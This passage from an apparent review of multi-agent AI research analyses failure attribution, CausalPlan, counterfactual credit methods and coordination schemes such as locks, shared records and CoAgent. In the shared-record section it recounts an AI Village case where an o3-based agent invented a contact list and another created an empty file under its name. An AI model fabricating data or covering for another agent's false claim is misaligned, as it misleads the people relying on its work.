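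The standard definition also assumes that exactly one agent acts at a time. But in the earlier case of the faulty canary, the failure came largely from the timing of two agents' actions, and a method that must name one agent and one step would hide this.

People who read the same log often disagree about which steps contributed to a failure. For *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), three annotators marked every step they thought had contributed. All three agreed on only 16.2% of the marked steps, and 56.1% had just one vote. In *MAESTRO* (2026), several language models received the same information and definitions of failure but sometimes attributed the failure differently.

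Some benchmarks, such as Who&When, settle disagreements over labels by discussion, and *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) uses much the same procedure. Discussion can correct careless labels, but it can also reduce an unclear case to one official answer, so a method that gives another defensible answer is marked wrong. An accuracy of 50% may therefore understate how useful a method is.

Researchers can avoid this problem by causing the failures themselves. *When Agentic Executions Fail* (2026) introduces a benchmark of 275 runs with ten kinds of planted fault, such as a corrupted tool result or a message sent to the wrong agent. It includes fault-free runs on the same inputs for comparison. The experimenters know where they planted each fault, so nobody has to vote on its location. However, planted faults may be easier to spot than agents' own errors, and neither of the two examples given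 here requires an agent to misjudge the effect of its own action.

### Does finding the cause help agents foresee it?

Correctly identifying the action that caused a failure would not show that the agent lacked a causal model. In the earlier example of two jobs on a shared server, delaying agent B's job would have prevented the failure, so B's launch could be the decisive error. But B may have lacked information, mispredicted the outcome or ignored its own prediction. An experimenter would still have to test what B knew and predicted.

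Researchers have measured benefits mostly from hindsight, when an agent retries a task after someone has pointed out its mistake, sometimes with help from a model that has seen the answer. Foresight would mean avoiding a similar mistake in a new task, before anyone has seen an agent fail at it. Qi, Ma and colleagues (2026) write in their survey of multi-agent systems, *Beyond Individual Intelligence*, that existing systems largely cannot turn a diagnosis into better roles or coordination.

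CausalFlow saves each wrong step with its correction. Bonagiri and colleagues suggest training agents on these pairs, but they report results only for repairing failed runs. An agent trained this way might learn to check the server's queue before launching a job, or it might learn only to avoid one particular launch. An experimenter could test which it learned by giving it a new server with different rules and asking it, before it acts, how its job will affect the others.

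## Teaching agents to predict their effects on one another

Sapkota and colleagues propose giving agents causal models so that each can predict how its actions will affect the others. Nguyen, Do and colleagues (2025) tried something similar in *CausalPlan*, using the two-player cooking game Overcooked. The players put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, fill a dish and deliver it. Each delivery earns 20 shared points.

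A language model that controls one of the players in a cooking game sometimes chooses actions that can't work, such as putting an onion in the pot before picking one up. Nguyen and colleagues blame such mistakes on poor causal reasoning. Their method, CausalPlan, uses a causal graph learned from recorded games to correct the model's choices without retraining it.

### From game logs to a decision

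The logs come from 200,000 steps played by MEP, a program that other researchers had trained by reinforcement learning to cooperate with many kinds of partner. CausalPlan describes each step by features that are either 1 or 0, such as "this player is holding an onion" or "the pot contains two onions". In the simplest kitchen, the Cramped Room, 14 features describe the situation, including what the other player is holding, and 7 record the player's own previous action. Walking doesn't count as an action, so a player carrying an onion across the room is still recorded as "picking up an onion" until it does something else.

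For each of the seven possible next actions, a neural network learns to predict from these features whether MEP takes that action. Every link from a feature j to an action i also has a weight ηⱼᵢ between 0 and 1, which is meant to be the probability that the feature is a cause of the action. Training adjusts the networks and the weights to minimise:

L = −average of Σ log P(aᵢ | situation, previous action) − λ Σ ηⱼᵢ × log P(eⱼᵢ = 1)

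The first part is large when the networks gave a low probability to what MEP did. The second part is a penalty for each link the graph keeps, where P(eⱼᵢ = 1) is the link's prior probability. Since λ is only 10⁻⁷, the penalty is tiny and probably removes few weak links.

The weights form a matrix with a row for each next action and a column for each feature. An action's causal score is the sum of the weights in its row for the features that are currently 1.

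During a game, the language model proposes several actions, each with a probability. For each action, CausalPlan adds γ times this probability to (1 − γ) times its causal score. It then applies a softmax to turn the sums into probabilities.

Suppose the player has just picked up an onion and the pot contains two onions. In the published matrix for the Cramped Room, picking up an onion has a weight of 0.6 for putting an onion in the pot, 0.5 for placing it on the counter and 0 for filling a dish with soup. A pot with two onions has a weight of 0.9 for putting an onion in the pot. The table uses these weights, with all others set to 0 and γ set to 0.5, the usual value. The language model's probabilities are invented.

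| Proposed action | Language model | Causal score | Combined score | Final probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put the onion in the pot | 30% | 1.5 | 0.90 | 47% |
| Place the onion on the counter | 50% | 0.5 | 0.50 | 32% |
| Fill a dish with soup | 20% | 0 | 0.10 | 21% |

The sensible action is now the most likely, but filling a dish, which is impossible because there is no soup yet, has become slightly more likely. A softmax gives similar probabilities to scores this close together. The scores might be further apart with all the other weights included.

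If the language model proposes only actions that don't exist in the game, CausalPlan discards them and takes the action with the highest causal score. In this example, the player would put the onion in the pot.

### How much it helped

Nguyen and colleagues tested four openly available models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Each played with five partners trained by reinforcement learning, in five kitchens. The table shows the average score without CausalPlan and then with it:

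| Kitchen | Gemma-7B | Llama-8B | Qwen-14B | Llama-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 121 → 141 | 111 → 151 | 117 → 163 | 144 → 179 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 88 → 123 | 163 → 182 | 224 → 232 | 248 → 267 |
| Coordination Ring | 79 → 83 | 80 → 77 | 76 → 121 | 125 → 157 |
| Forced Coordination | 17 → 17 | 9 → 16 | 16 → 17 | 35 → 39 |
| Counter Circuit | 73 → 79 | 84 → 91 | 48 → 93 | 89 → 112 |

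Qwen-14B gained the most, an average of 29 points, or about one and a half extra soups per game. The paper reports this as 29%, but the figure is the average difference in points. Llama-70B gained 22 points, and the two smallest models gained 13 and 14. Nguyen and colleagues also report fewer invalid actions with CausalPlan and show this in a chart for the Cramped Room.

Part of the gain comes from the prompting rather than from the matrix. CausalPlan splits the prompt in two and has a separate model with 35 billion parameters write an analysis of the scene before the player chooses an action. For Llama-8B in the Cramped Room, this step alone raised the score from 111 to 121. Reweighting the player's proposals then raised it to 141, and adding the fallback action raised it to 151.

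With Llama-70B, CausalPlan beat all five reinforcement-learning programs in three of the five kitchens, averaged over both player positions. Its biggest lead was in Asymmetric Advantages, where it scored 259 and the best of the five programs scored 185. But Llama-70B scored 248 there without CausalPlan, so most of that lead comes from the language model. CausalPlan also raised scores by about 30% with partners trained to imitate human players, though no people took part.

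These results provide little evidence that the agents can predict what a partner will do, which is the ability that matters most to the 2025 claim. A cook working alone could also try to use an onion it hasn't picked up, so avoiding this mistake doesn't require predicting a partner's actions. In Forced Coordination, the kitchen designed to make the players depend on each other, the gain averaged only 3 points, and for three of the four models it was smaller than the variation between runs.

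More capable models may also need less help of this kind. In earlier work, GPT-3.5 averaged 153 points across the same kitchens without a causal matrix, while Llama-70B averaged 151 with one. Nguyen and colleagues did not test large commercial models or teams of more than two. CausalPlan also lengthened a game with Llama-8B from about 5 minutes to 15.

### Effects or habits?

CausalPlan's matrix predicts what MEP would do next, not what an action would cause. In the notation of Markov games, it describes a policy π, while P, the rule by which the environment changes, describes the effects of actions. The graph has no arrow from the player's action to the contents of the pot, the partner's hands or the partner's next move. The partner's previous action isn't among the features either, because including it would have made the graph harder to learn.

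A graph could correctly describe how what MEP sees affects what it does. But a player who copies MEP's choices without knowing their effects can't work out what to do when the rules change. If soup needed two onions instead of three, for example, the matrix would still favour adding a third.

Nguyen and colleagues provide good evidence that the matrix depends on the player's habits. They trained a second matrix on games that Llama-8B played under the same rules. The weight from picking up an onion to putting one in the pot fell from 0.6 to 0, although any player must be holding an onion to put it in the pot. The weight from delivering soup to picking up the next onion fell from 0.7 to 0.

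The scores fit this explanation. Llama-8B scored 151 in the Cramped Room with the matrix from MEP's games, but only 125 with the matrix from its own games. The latter is barely more than the 121 it scored with the two prompts alone, and the results varied by about 31 points between runs. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from copying a more skilled player. That can be useful, but a simpler method might do it equally well. A fair comparison would replace the matrix with an ordinary predictor of MEP's next action, without a causal graph, and keep everything else the same.

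Nguyen and colleagues also argue that their method can recover the true causal graph from enough data. They assume that no hidden factor affects both a feature and the next action, that the graph has no cycles, and that every causal link leaves a statistical trace in the data. They also assume that an action equals a function of its causes plus random noise that doesn't depend on those causes.

The first assumption is doubtful because the features leave out where the players are standing. A player next to the onions is more likely to have just picked one up, and its position also affects what it does next. The assumption about noise can't hold for actions coded as 0 or 1, except in trivial cases, because the possible values of the noise depend on the causes. If the function gives 0.9, the noise must be 0.1 or −0.9 to produce a 1 or a 0, but if the function gives 0.5, the noise must be 0.5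 or −0.5.

To avoid cycles, CausalPlan also deletes the weaker of two links that run in opposite directions. This discards real information, because picking up an onion can lead to filling the pot, which can lead to picking up the next onion. These events happen at different times, so they don't form a cycle. The argument may still be useful as a list of requirements for a better method, but it doesn't show that this matrix contains causes.

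### Credit for making a difference

Agents can also learn from the effects of their own actions. Teams in reinforcement learning often share a single reward, which makes this difficult because an agent whose action was useless still gets rewarded when its partner does well.

Difference rewards compare the team's actual reward with what it would have been if one agent had acted differently. In *Measuring Counterfactual Credit in a Replayable Wildfire-Suppression Benchmark* (2026), for example, a simulator replays one step of a fire without one agent's firefighting, using the same random events. The agent's credit is the amount of burning it prevented. The method requires a simulator and a sensible choice of what the agent would otherwise have done.

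Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients*, proposed a method, COMA, that needs neither. It trains a critic, a network that predicts the team's total future reward Q from the state of the environment and every agent's action. An agent's credit, called its advantage, is:

Aᵢ = Q(s, aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) − Σ πᵢ(a′ᵢ | hᵢ) × Q(s, a′ᵢ, a₋ᵢ)

The sum runs over every action a′ᵢ that agent i could have taken, and hᵢ is what the agent has seen and done so far. The formula compares the chosen action with the agent's average action in that situation, holding the other agents' actions a₋ᵢ fixed. Training makes actions with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

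Suppose purchasing agents A and B share a budget that covers only one order. The team earns 10 if exactly one of them buys, 0 if neither does, and −5 if both do. A currently buys 80% of the time and B 50%. In one round A buys and B waits, so the team earns 10. Their advantages are:

A: 10 − (0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0) = 2

B: 10 − (0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−5)) = 7.5

When A buys and B waits, B gets more credit than A, because A would probably have bought anyway, while B's usual mixture of choices would have pushed the team over budget half the time. If both buy, A's advantage is −3 and B's is −7.5. With a plain shared reward, both agents would receive 10 in the first case and −5 in the second. An action that doesn't affect the team's reward gets an advantage of 0, whatever that reward is.

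Foerster and colleagues tested COMA on small battles in the strategy game StarCraft, where each agent controlled one unit and could see only part of the battlefield. On average, COMA performed significantly better than similar methods without the counterfactual comparison. However, it uses the critic, which predicts what would happen if an agent acted differently, only in training. After training, the agents keep the behavior the critic helped them learn but act without its predictions.

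The method also covers only interventions on single actions. In the example, it holds B's choice fixed when evaluating A's, so it doesn't account for how B would change its policy if A became known for always buying.

In 2019, Jaques and colleagues instead rewarded agents for influencing each other. As *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026) explains, such a reward compares how an agent's alternative actions would change another agent's behaviour. One measure of influence is the mutual information between the first agent's action and the second agent's response, which is how much knowing the action tells us about the response. It is 0 if the second agent behaves the same way whatever the first agent does.

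Suppose A is equally likely to buy or wait, and B waits 90% of the time when A buys and 10% of the time when A waits. Without knowing what A did, we'd expect B to wait half the time. The influence is:

0.9 × log₂(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × log₂(0.1/0.5) = 0.53 bits

This is an average over interventions on A's action, so it measures an effect on another agent, which CausalPlan's matrix does not. But it doesn't measure whether the effect is good, since an agent that keeps deleting its colleague's files also has a lot of influence. A reward for influence therefore makes sense only alongside a reward for the task, and even then it could encourage agents to interfere with work that was going well.

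### Training language models on their effects

Counterfactual credit is harder to calculate for language models because an action may be an entire message, and nobody can list every message an agent might have written. In *The Trace Is the State*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) instead have the agent write several alternative messages at the same point in a run, then let the rest of the team finish the job several times after each one.

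Suppose a reasoning agent writes four alternative plans for a mathematics problem, and another agent tries to solve the problem four times with each plan. It succeeds three times with the first plan, twice with the second, once with the third and twice with the fourth. The first plan's credit is its success rate minus the average for the other three:

0.75 − (0.5 + 0.25 + 0.5) / 3 = 0.33

Training then makes the first plan more likely. The method, called C3, resembles the reruns that researchers use to find the cause of a failure, but it also applies to successful runs and doesn't require anyone to identify a mistake.

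Chen and colleagues checked these estimates against more careful ones based on 16 continuations per message. C3's rankings, from 4 continuations, had a correlation of 0.69 with the careful rankings. Two sets of careful rankings had a correlation of only 0.73 with each other, so C3 came close to the best one could expect. A critic trained on the same runs reached 0.29. Its low correlation is a reason to doubt methods like COMA for language models, at least when the critic has so little data, although the comparison covers only a two-agent team.

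Chen and colleagues used C3 to train such a team, which scored 8.28 percentage points higher on MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, than a team trained with the stronger of two rival methods. They repeated the training five times, and the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.001). This is the clearest evidence so far that rewarding messages for their effects on a teammate can improve a team of language models.

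C3 requires everything that affects what happens next to be in the trace or drawn again at random from the right distribution. A mathematics problem meets this condition, but a shared calendar that a colleague has since edited does not. Longer runs are also harder because the continuations are divided among more messages. With eight continuations per problem and five messages to judge, each message gets fewer than two on average, and a message with no alternative can't be compared with anything. A May 2026 survey, *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces*, found C3 to be the only method in its collection that estimated counterfactual credit for single messages, and listed the growing amount of computation as its main limitation.

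Li, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration*, measured an agent's contribution by removing the whole agent. They trained pairs in which a Thinker writes out some reasoning and a Solver then gives the answer. The Thinker's credit is the pair's reward minus the reward when the Solver answers alone, so the Thinker gets no credit if the Solver would have been right anyway. This method needs far fewer runs than the Shapley values that researchers have computed for failed runs.

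The gains were smaller. With four language models, pairs trained this way scored 1.0 to 2.2 percentage points higher on MATH500 than pairs trained on a shared reward. One percentage point is just five problems, but the difference favored this training with all four models. Results on other tests were mixed. On AMC23, a set of competition problems, the score rose from 20% to 35% for one model and fell from 57.5% to 45% for another. When Li and colleagues switched to a different training algorithm, one model scored lower even on MATH500, with 84.4% against 87.0% for shared reward. The counterfactual method also used more computation, so a fair comparison would give the shared-reward pairs the same amount.

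Removing an agent measures the value of its presence rather than the value of what it wrote. Chen and colleagues point out that a Solver which receives no reasoning is in an unusual situation, and this shifts the credit of every possible message by the same amount. The shift doesn't change how the messages rank, but it may make comparisons between agents misleading.

Li and colleagues also had the Thinker and the Solver each rate their own contribution and their partner's, and used the ratings to adjust the reward slightly. The results were again close to those for a shared reward. On MATH500, the model that had done worse with counterfactual credit scored 87.0% with either reward. This doesn't tell us whether the ratings were accurate. A more direct test would compare them with the measured effect of removing each agent.

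An agent trained by any of these methods might learn to predict its effects, or it might only learn what kind of message works with its current partner. Changing the partner would show which it had learned. Suppose a Thinker has learned to write short outlines because its Solver ignores long ones, and we then replace the Solver with one that needs every step spelled out. A Thinker that can predict the effects of its messages will adapt after learning about the change, while one that has only learned a habit will need more training. Richens and Everitt's theorem gives a reason to expect causal models in agents that cope with many such changes, but training with one fixed partner doesn't require an agent to cope with any.

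### Asking an agent to think about its partner

Prompting takes fewer resources than training. A typical partner-modelling prompt instructs the agent to work out what its partner has seen, believes and wants, predict the partner's next action, and only then choose its own.

The best controlled evidence comes from the game with five agents and five forks. Prompting the agents to think about the others almost eliminated deadlocks, but perhaps only because it made their choices more varied.

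Not every prompt of this kind helps. Ballestero and colleagues found that telling models they were playing with copies of themselves made little difference. The prompt gave a fact about the partner, but the model still had to work out what followed from it. In CausalPlan, the separate analysis of the scene improved Llama-8B's performance by less than the variation between runs without it.

An agent can predict what its partner will do without predicting how its own actions will affect the partner. For example, it may correctly expect its partner to edit a file this afternoon but fail to see that its own edit this morning will make the partner start over. To test whether the agent foresees this, we have to ask it what the partner will do if the agent edits the file and what the partner will do if the agent leaves the file alone. If the answers are the same, the agent expects to have no effect.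 An experimenter can check both predictions by running the partner from the same starting point with and without the edit. Most experiments on partner modelling don't ask for both predictions, so their results can't show whether a prompt improved the agent's causal reasoning or only made it more cautious.

The influence measure can help developers choose where to ask for predictions. As Chen and colleagues note, there is no effect to predict if a partner behaves the same way whatever it reads. In that case, the developer should first find out why the partner ignores its messages.

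Developers can also use measured effects to choose an agent's prompt. In *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models*, a method called CREDIT replays a team's whole run with and without an agent seeking more information, in several worlds that differ only in what is hidden from that agent. It uses the difference between the runs, minus the cost of asking, to decide which prompt wording to try next. The developer's program does the causal reasoning, and the agent only needs to follow the resulting instructions.

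### Games in which causal reasoning gained nothing

One theoretical result seems to count against this whole line of work. *Sequential Causal Normal Form Games* (Thumm, 2025) found no game, among those it tested, in which agents would do better if they could choose between different kinds of causal reasoning.

In these games a leader acts first and a follower then responds. We find the standard solution, a Stackelberg equilibrium, by working backwards. We first work out the follower's best response to each action the leader could take, and then choose the action that gives the leader the best result. Unlike the structural causal games of Hammond and colleagues, Thumm's version also lets each agent choose how it decides, with three options that correspond to seeing, doing and imagining. The agent can follow its instinct, choose deliberately, or note its instinct and then decide whether to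 override it.

Thumm compared the two solutions in 50 randomly generated games and in 50 runs of five games he designed to favour causal reasoning, such as a prisoner's dilemma in which the players have an instinct to cooperate. Both solutions produced the same total payoff in all 100 comparisons. Leaders followed their instincts in 96% of cases, but took the same actions they would have chosen deliberately. A simulation of 240 government contracts gave the same result.

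The extra options don't change the outcome, because the follower responds to what the leader did and not to how the leader decided. A rational leader uses instinct only when it picks the action that deliberation would have picked.

This doesn't mean that predicting one's effect on others is worthless, because the standard solution already assumes that the leader does this perfectly. One of Thumm's own examples shows how much the prediction can be worth. Two players each choose one of three options. If both choose the first, each earns 15. If both choose the second, each earns 10, and for the third it is 5. If they choose differently, they earn nothing. A follower that sees the leader's choice will match it. A leader that doesn't foresee this and picks at random gets the pair an average total of:

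(30 + 20 + 10) / 3 = 20

A leader that foresees it picks the first option, and the total is 30. Correct causal reasoning therefore adds 10 to the total in this game. Thumm's comparison shows no gain because both of his solutions include this reasoning.

Thumm anticipates the objection that his argument is circular, since he assumes rational responses and then shows that they leave nothing to gain. He replies that this is the point, and that any theory in which all agents respond optimally will have the same problem. He concludes that such theories are "fundamentally incompatible with causal reasoning advantages". This goes too far, because in the game from Mishra and colleagues, everyone was rational and an agent still gained by committing to an option that looked worse, because it correctly predicted the other agent's response.

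The right response to a leader's action sometimes also depends on how the leader decided. When the two purchasing agents had separate budgets, A bought mostly when demand was high. A follower that can't see demand could treat A's purchase as a sign of high demand, but not if A's instructions were to buy every morning regardless. Thumm's framework lets the follower learn how the leader decided, but this information made no difference in his tests, which suggests that the leader's instincts in those games revealed little that the follower needed to know.

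Thumm did not test language models but lists this as future work. His baseline assumes perfect prediction, and language models often fall short of that. The three-option game would make a simple first test. An experimenter would tell a model that it moves first, ask it what the other player will do after each option, and then let it choose. A better causal model might help a language model that expects the follower to choose at random, but would not help one that predicts correctly and still picks the third option.

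## Arranging the work so that agents interfere less

An agent doesn't need to predict its effects on another agent's work if it can't affect that work. A developer can therefore limit what each agent can change, or when, instead of teaching agents to predict better. Software engineers and database designers have long used such limits to keep people and ordinary programs from interfering with each other.

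### What a boundary guarantees

Suppose a company wants to change the agent that searches for suppliers without rechecking the agent that pays them. *Local Causal Reasoning in Multiagent Systems*, by Chakraborty, Caulfield and Pym, works out when this is safe. It models a system as a set of components, each with a rule for what it does next and a list of the other components that the rule takes into account. An intervention replaces one or more rules, for example by giving an agent a new policy, but leaves the lists unchanged.

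An interface is a set of components that belongs to both sides of a system, which we can call left and right. It must meet three conditions:

1. Each component on the left depends only on the left side and the interface.
2. Each component on the right depends only on the right side and the interface.
3. Each component in the interface depends only on the interface.

If someone changes rules on the right but not the interface, every fact already established about the left still holds, because neither the left nor the interface depends on the changed components.

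Their example is a system that answers questions using documents. One component finds and ranks the documents, and the other drafts an answer and has a guard that blocks unsafe drafts. The interface between them is a port that holds the text the drafting component reads. If a developer has shown that the guard blocks unsafe drafts whatever text is in the port, that remains true when the search program is replaced.

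An interface prevents side effects, but false or low-quality text can still pass through it. A new search program can put worse text in the port, and the answers may get worse as a result. In the purchasing case from the beginning, the false safety statement reached the deciding agent in the briefing, which that agent was supposed to read.

Stricter rules about what agents may send each other can catch some errors. Reid and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that asks a booking agent for a flight to Sydney in plain text. The chatbot doesn't say where the traveller is starting from, so the booking agent assumes the traveller is an executive leaving from head office and books business class from the wrong airport. If the chatbot has to fill in a form, the booking agent can see that the departure airport is blank and ask for it, but the form would not catch an airport that was entered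 wrongly.

The third condition rules out many things that agents share. A budget balance isn't an interface in this sense if both agents' purchases change it. Fixed allowances would qualify because neither agent can alter them. In the earlier example, two agents shared a budget of 100 and each order cost 60. The company could give A an allowance of 60 and B one of 40. A's purchases would then have no effect on B, but B could never buy anything.

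### Locks and shared records

A lock reserves something for one agent at a time. Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes how 16 of Anthropic's agents used locks on tasks while writing a compiler. An agent claimed a task by adding a text file, named after the task, to a shared folder. If two agents claimed the same task, Git accepted only the first claim, and the second agent had to choose another task. After finishing, an agent merged its work with everyone else's and removed its file. There was no orchestrator, and the agents had no other way to send messages.

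This worked well while the agents had hundreds of separate failing tests to choose from. Then they tried to compile the Linux kernel, which was one huge task. They all hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote each other's fixes. Carlini doesn't explain why the locks didn't prevent this. The agents may have claimed tasks with different names that led to the same bug.

He divided the work again with the help of GCC, an established compiler. A new test program compiled most of the kernel's files, chosen at random, with GCC and the rest with the agents' compiler. If the kernel ran, the agents' compiler had handled its share correctly. If it didn't, the test program could switch some of that share to GCC and try again, to narrow down which files caused the failure. Each agent could then work on a different bug in different files.

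The test program was in effect running interventions when it changed which compiler handled a file and checked whether the failure went away. The agents didn't have to work out what the others were fixing, because the test gave them different problems. They eventually produced a 100,000-line compiler that could build Linux, for just under $20,000. Without a comparison run, we can't tell how much the locks contributed.

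A lock on a task can also fail after an agent finishes and releases it, because a second agent that doesn't know the task is done can claim it and do it again. In *Before the Pull Request*, Sarkar (2026) tested a remedy using grite, a system he built. Grite keeps an append-only record inside the project's Git repository, so agents can add entries about what they have claimed, changed or finished but cannot alter old ones. Each agent has its own copy, and copies with the same entries always show the same state of the work, even if the entries arrived in a different order.

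Sarkar simulated 32 agents that chose from the same list of tasks:

| Arrangement | Completed work that repeated a finished task | Conflicting edits | New tasks finished per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| No coordination | 78% | 410 | 2.33 |
| Locks only | 64% | 138 | 3.84 |
| Locks and shared record | 0% | 48 | 8.00 |

The agents were simple programs, not language models, and those with the shared record always skipped tasks it listed as finished, so the 0% follows almost directly from the design. The large amount of repeated work that remained with locks alone is more informative. A language-model agent might ignore the record or the locks, since grite cannot enforce either.

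There is some evidence that language-model agents use such a record. In *Verifying Coordination in Parallel Coding Agents*, Muku (2026) had one agent record which of two login modules a team had approved, a fact that could not be learned from the code. Later agents with the record chose the right module every time, and those without it chose the wrong one every time, with both a large and a small Claude model. The agents without the record failed because they lacked this fact, so a better causal model would not have helped them.

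But agents can trust a record too much. Reid and colleagues recount a 2025 case from AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies work together. An agent based on OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts. Another agent, asked to look it up, created an empty file with the list's name. Four agents then spent four days searching for the list, although people repeatedly told them it did not exist. A record of which agent created the file, and from what source, would have made the mistake easier to spot.

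### Scheduling by declared scope

Locks take effect when an agent is about to start. A scheduler separates the work earlier, but it needs more information in advance. In NP-Bench, Muku's benchmark for teams of coding agents, each task comes with a declared scope, which lists the files the agent will change, and a list of the contracts the agent will rely on, which are agreed formats for data that one part of a program passes to another.

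The planner uses these lists to keep tasks that would change the same file out of the same batch, and to merge the work of an agent that changes a contract before the work of any agent that relies on that contract. If the lists are accurate and the tasks have no circular dependencies, agents in the same batch never change the same file.

Muku compares three arrangements: the agents work without coordination, an agent gets a warning when another agent has changed something relevant, or an agent gets a plan before it starts. The first two rows of the table come from nine scripted scenarios. The other rows come from runs in which live agents had to cope with a program's switch from storing invoice amounts in dollars to storing them in whole cents.

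| Test | No coordination | Warning | Plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted scenarios that merged and worked | 1 of 9 | 4 of 9 | 9 of 9 |
| Merge conflicts in those scenarios | 13 | 12 | 0 |
| Live runs that worked, Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 | 15 of 15 |
| Live runs that worked, GPT-5-Codex | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Live runs that worked, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 3 of 5 |

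In the scripted scenarios, warnings worked as well as plans when one task followed another, but when agents worked at the same time, the warnings came after the conflicting edits and made no difference.

It is less clear why the plan did so well in the live runs. The warning said only that a teammate might be editing something, while the plan gave the exact new format and told the agent to write for it. An agent can write correct code even if it learns late that the new field holds cents, so the plan's details may have mattered more than its early timing. Muku acknowledges this problem and suggests testing a detailed warning that arrives late.

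A plan is also useless if agents ignore it. In five runs, Muku told an Opus 4.8 agent to stay out of a file that another agent owned, and the Opus agent stayed out every time. This is encouraging, but the test was small and the boundary was very clear.

### Checks before merging

A developer who can't predict where agents' work will conflict can still check for conflicts before accepting it. The developer needs a test that fails when the combined work is wrong, but doesn't need declared scopes.

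The easiest way to find out whether two pull requests conflict is to try merging them. Subramanian and colleagues found that Git typically does this in 0.02 seconds. If 80 agents each open one pull request, there are 3,160 pairs (80 × 79 / 2), and checking them all at that speed takes about a minute. The researchers also built programs that predict which pairs will conflict, but sensibly recommend checking every pair when the check is this fast.

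A clean merge shows only that the edits don't conflict as text. Compiling the program, running its tests and comparing its behaviour with a specification are stronger checks, each slower than the one before. The edits in the invoice example would merge cleanly because the two agents changed different files, but a test that compares the total with the correct amount would catch the error.

Carlini began requiring agents' changes to pass the existing tests late in the compiler project, after new features had begun to break old ones. He reports that new features still frequently broke existing functions near the end. He also warns that the tests have to be nearly perfect, because otherwise an agent will solve the wrong problem. Such a check also runs after the agent has done the work, so a rejected change still wastes time and tokens.

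### Transactions and version checks

Database designers had to handle simultaneous changes long before language-model agents existed. Their usual standard is that the result must be the same as if the users had worked one after another, in some order. The faulty canary described earlier fails this standard.

The two classic ways to meet the standard are locks and version checks. With locks, a user reserves everything it reads or changes until it has finished. With version checks, users work without reserving anything, and the database then checks whether any data a user read has changed in the meantime. If so, that user starts again. *Position* (2026), a paper on adapting these methods to agents, explains that both become wasteful because a language model takes seconds or minutes to respond, while a database transaction takes microseconds. Agents therefore wait much longer for locks and lose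 much more work when they restart.

Lyu and colleagues' system, CoAgent, uses a third method. At the start, it sets the order in which the agents should appear to have worked. If an agent earlier in that order changes something a later agent has already read, CoAgent notifies the later agent, which judges whether the change matters and, if so, repairs only the affected part of its work.

The researchers put together ten pairs of office and server tasks that were likely to interfere, and ran each pair ten times with each method. The table gives the average speed for all ten pairs, and the time for one run of the canary case:

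| Method | Speed compared with taking turns | Canary case | Canary correct? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taking turns | 1.00 | 50.2 seconds | Yes |
| No coordination | about 1.5 | 31.8 seconds | No |
| Locks | 1.04 | 53.1 seconds | Yes |
| Version checks | 0.93 | 63.7 seconds | Yes |
| Notification and repair | 1.4 | 32.8 seconds | Yes |

Without coordination, only 13% of runs gave a correct result. Locks were slow because agents read widely at the start, so two agents often each held a lock that the other needed. CoAgent then had to undo and restart one agent's work, which happened 0.81 times per run. Version checks caused 0.95 restarts per run and used 1.83 times as many tokens as taking turns. With notifications, agents used 1.15 times as many tokens as when they took turns and gave correct results almost as often.

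In the original run of the canary case, agent B seemed not to know that A had repaired the service. When B received a notification of the repair, it looked at the service again and corrected its canary with one command.

The other runs support the same conclusion. The agents used DeepSeek V4 Flash, an inexpensive model, and misjudged whether a reported change mattered in only 5 of 100 runs. So even a cheap model can usually reason about cause and effect well enough to work out how another agent's change affects its own plan. This is easier than the foresight Sapkota and colleagues have in mind, because the agent reacts to a change that has already happened and has access to its own plan. The tests also involved only two agents at a time.

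The extra token use depends on the work. In *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies*, a form of version check added about 8% to token use on one set of tasks, while locks multiplied it by up to 1.6 with GPT-4o and up to 2.3 with Claude Sonnet 4.5. These results probably differ from CoAgent's partly because Lyu and colleagues chose tasks that were almost certain to collide.

CoAgent requires every tool to declare in advance what it reads and changes and, where possible, how to undo its changes. CoAgent can restore a server's old settings, for example, but cannot take back an email or a payment. It therefore holds actions that cannot be undone until every agent earlier in the order has finished.

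### Preventing the overspending

A lock or a version check would prevent the overspending in the shared-budget example, where both agents read the balance before either ordered.

With a lock, an agent must reserve the budget before it reads the balance:

1. A reserves the budget, reads 100 and orders for 60.
2. The payment system reduces the balance to 40, and A releases the budget.
3. B, which has been waiting, reserves the budget, reads 40 and doesn't order.

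The lock has to cover reading the balance as well as placing the order. If B read the balance first and locked the budget only to place its order, it would still be using the old figure of 100.

With a version check, nobody waits. Suppose the balance has version number 7 when both agents read it:

1. A sends an order for 60 on the condition that the version is still 7.
2. The payment system accepts it and changes the balance to 40 and the version to 8.
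3. B sends its order with the same condition, and the payment system rejects it.
4. B reads the balance again, sees 40 and gives up.

Neither agent needs to know the other's policy or even that the other exists. This also avoids the earlier problem in which neither agent buys because each expects the other to.

The shared record by itself would not help if both agents read it before either ordered. Both orders would go into the record, and every copy would then agree that the company had spent 120. The table compares the arrangements over an average of 100 rounds:

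| Arrangement | Orders placed | Rounds over budget |
|---|---|---|
| Both read first, no lock or version check | 100 | 41 |
| Fixed allowances of 60 for A and 40 for B | 50 | 0 |
| Lock | 59 | 0 |
| Version check | 59 | 0 |

The lock and the version check allow an order in each of the 59 rounds out of 100 in which at least one agent wants to buy. With fixed allowances, the company loses the 9 orders that B would have placed when A didn't buy. But neither the lock nor the version check gives priority to the more urgent order. If B needs components urgently and A doesn't, A still gets them if it orders first. To prevent this, the company would need a rule about priorities, or an agent that asks the other how urgent its order is.

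### Undeclared dependencies and waiting

All these methods can miss a dependency that nobody thought to declare or test. In the canary case, the two agents never changed the same service, so keeping their changes separate would not have prevented the failure. A planner like the one in NP-Bench could have scheduled A before B, but only if someone had declared what B would read.

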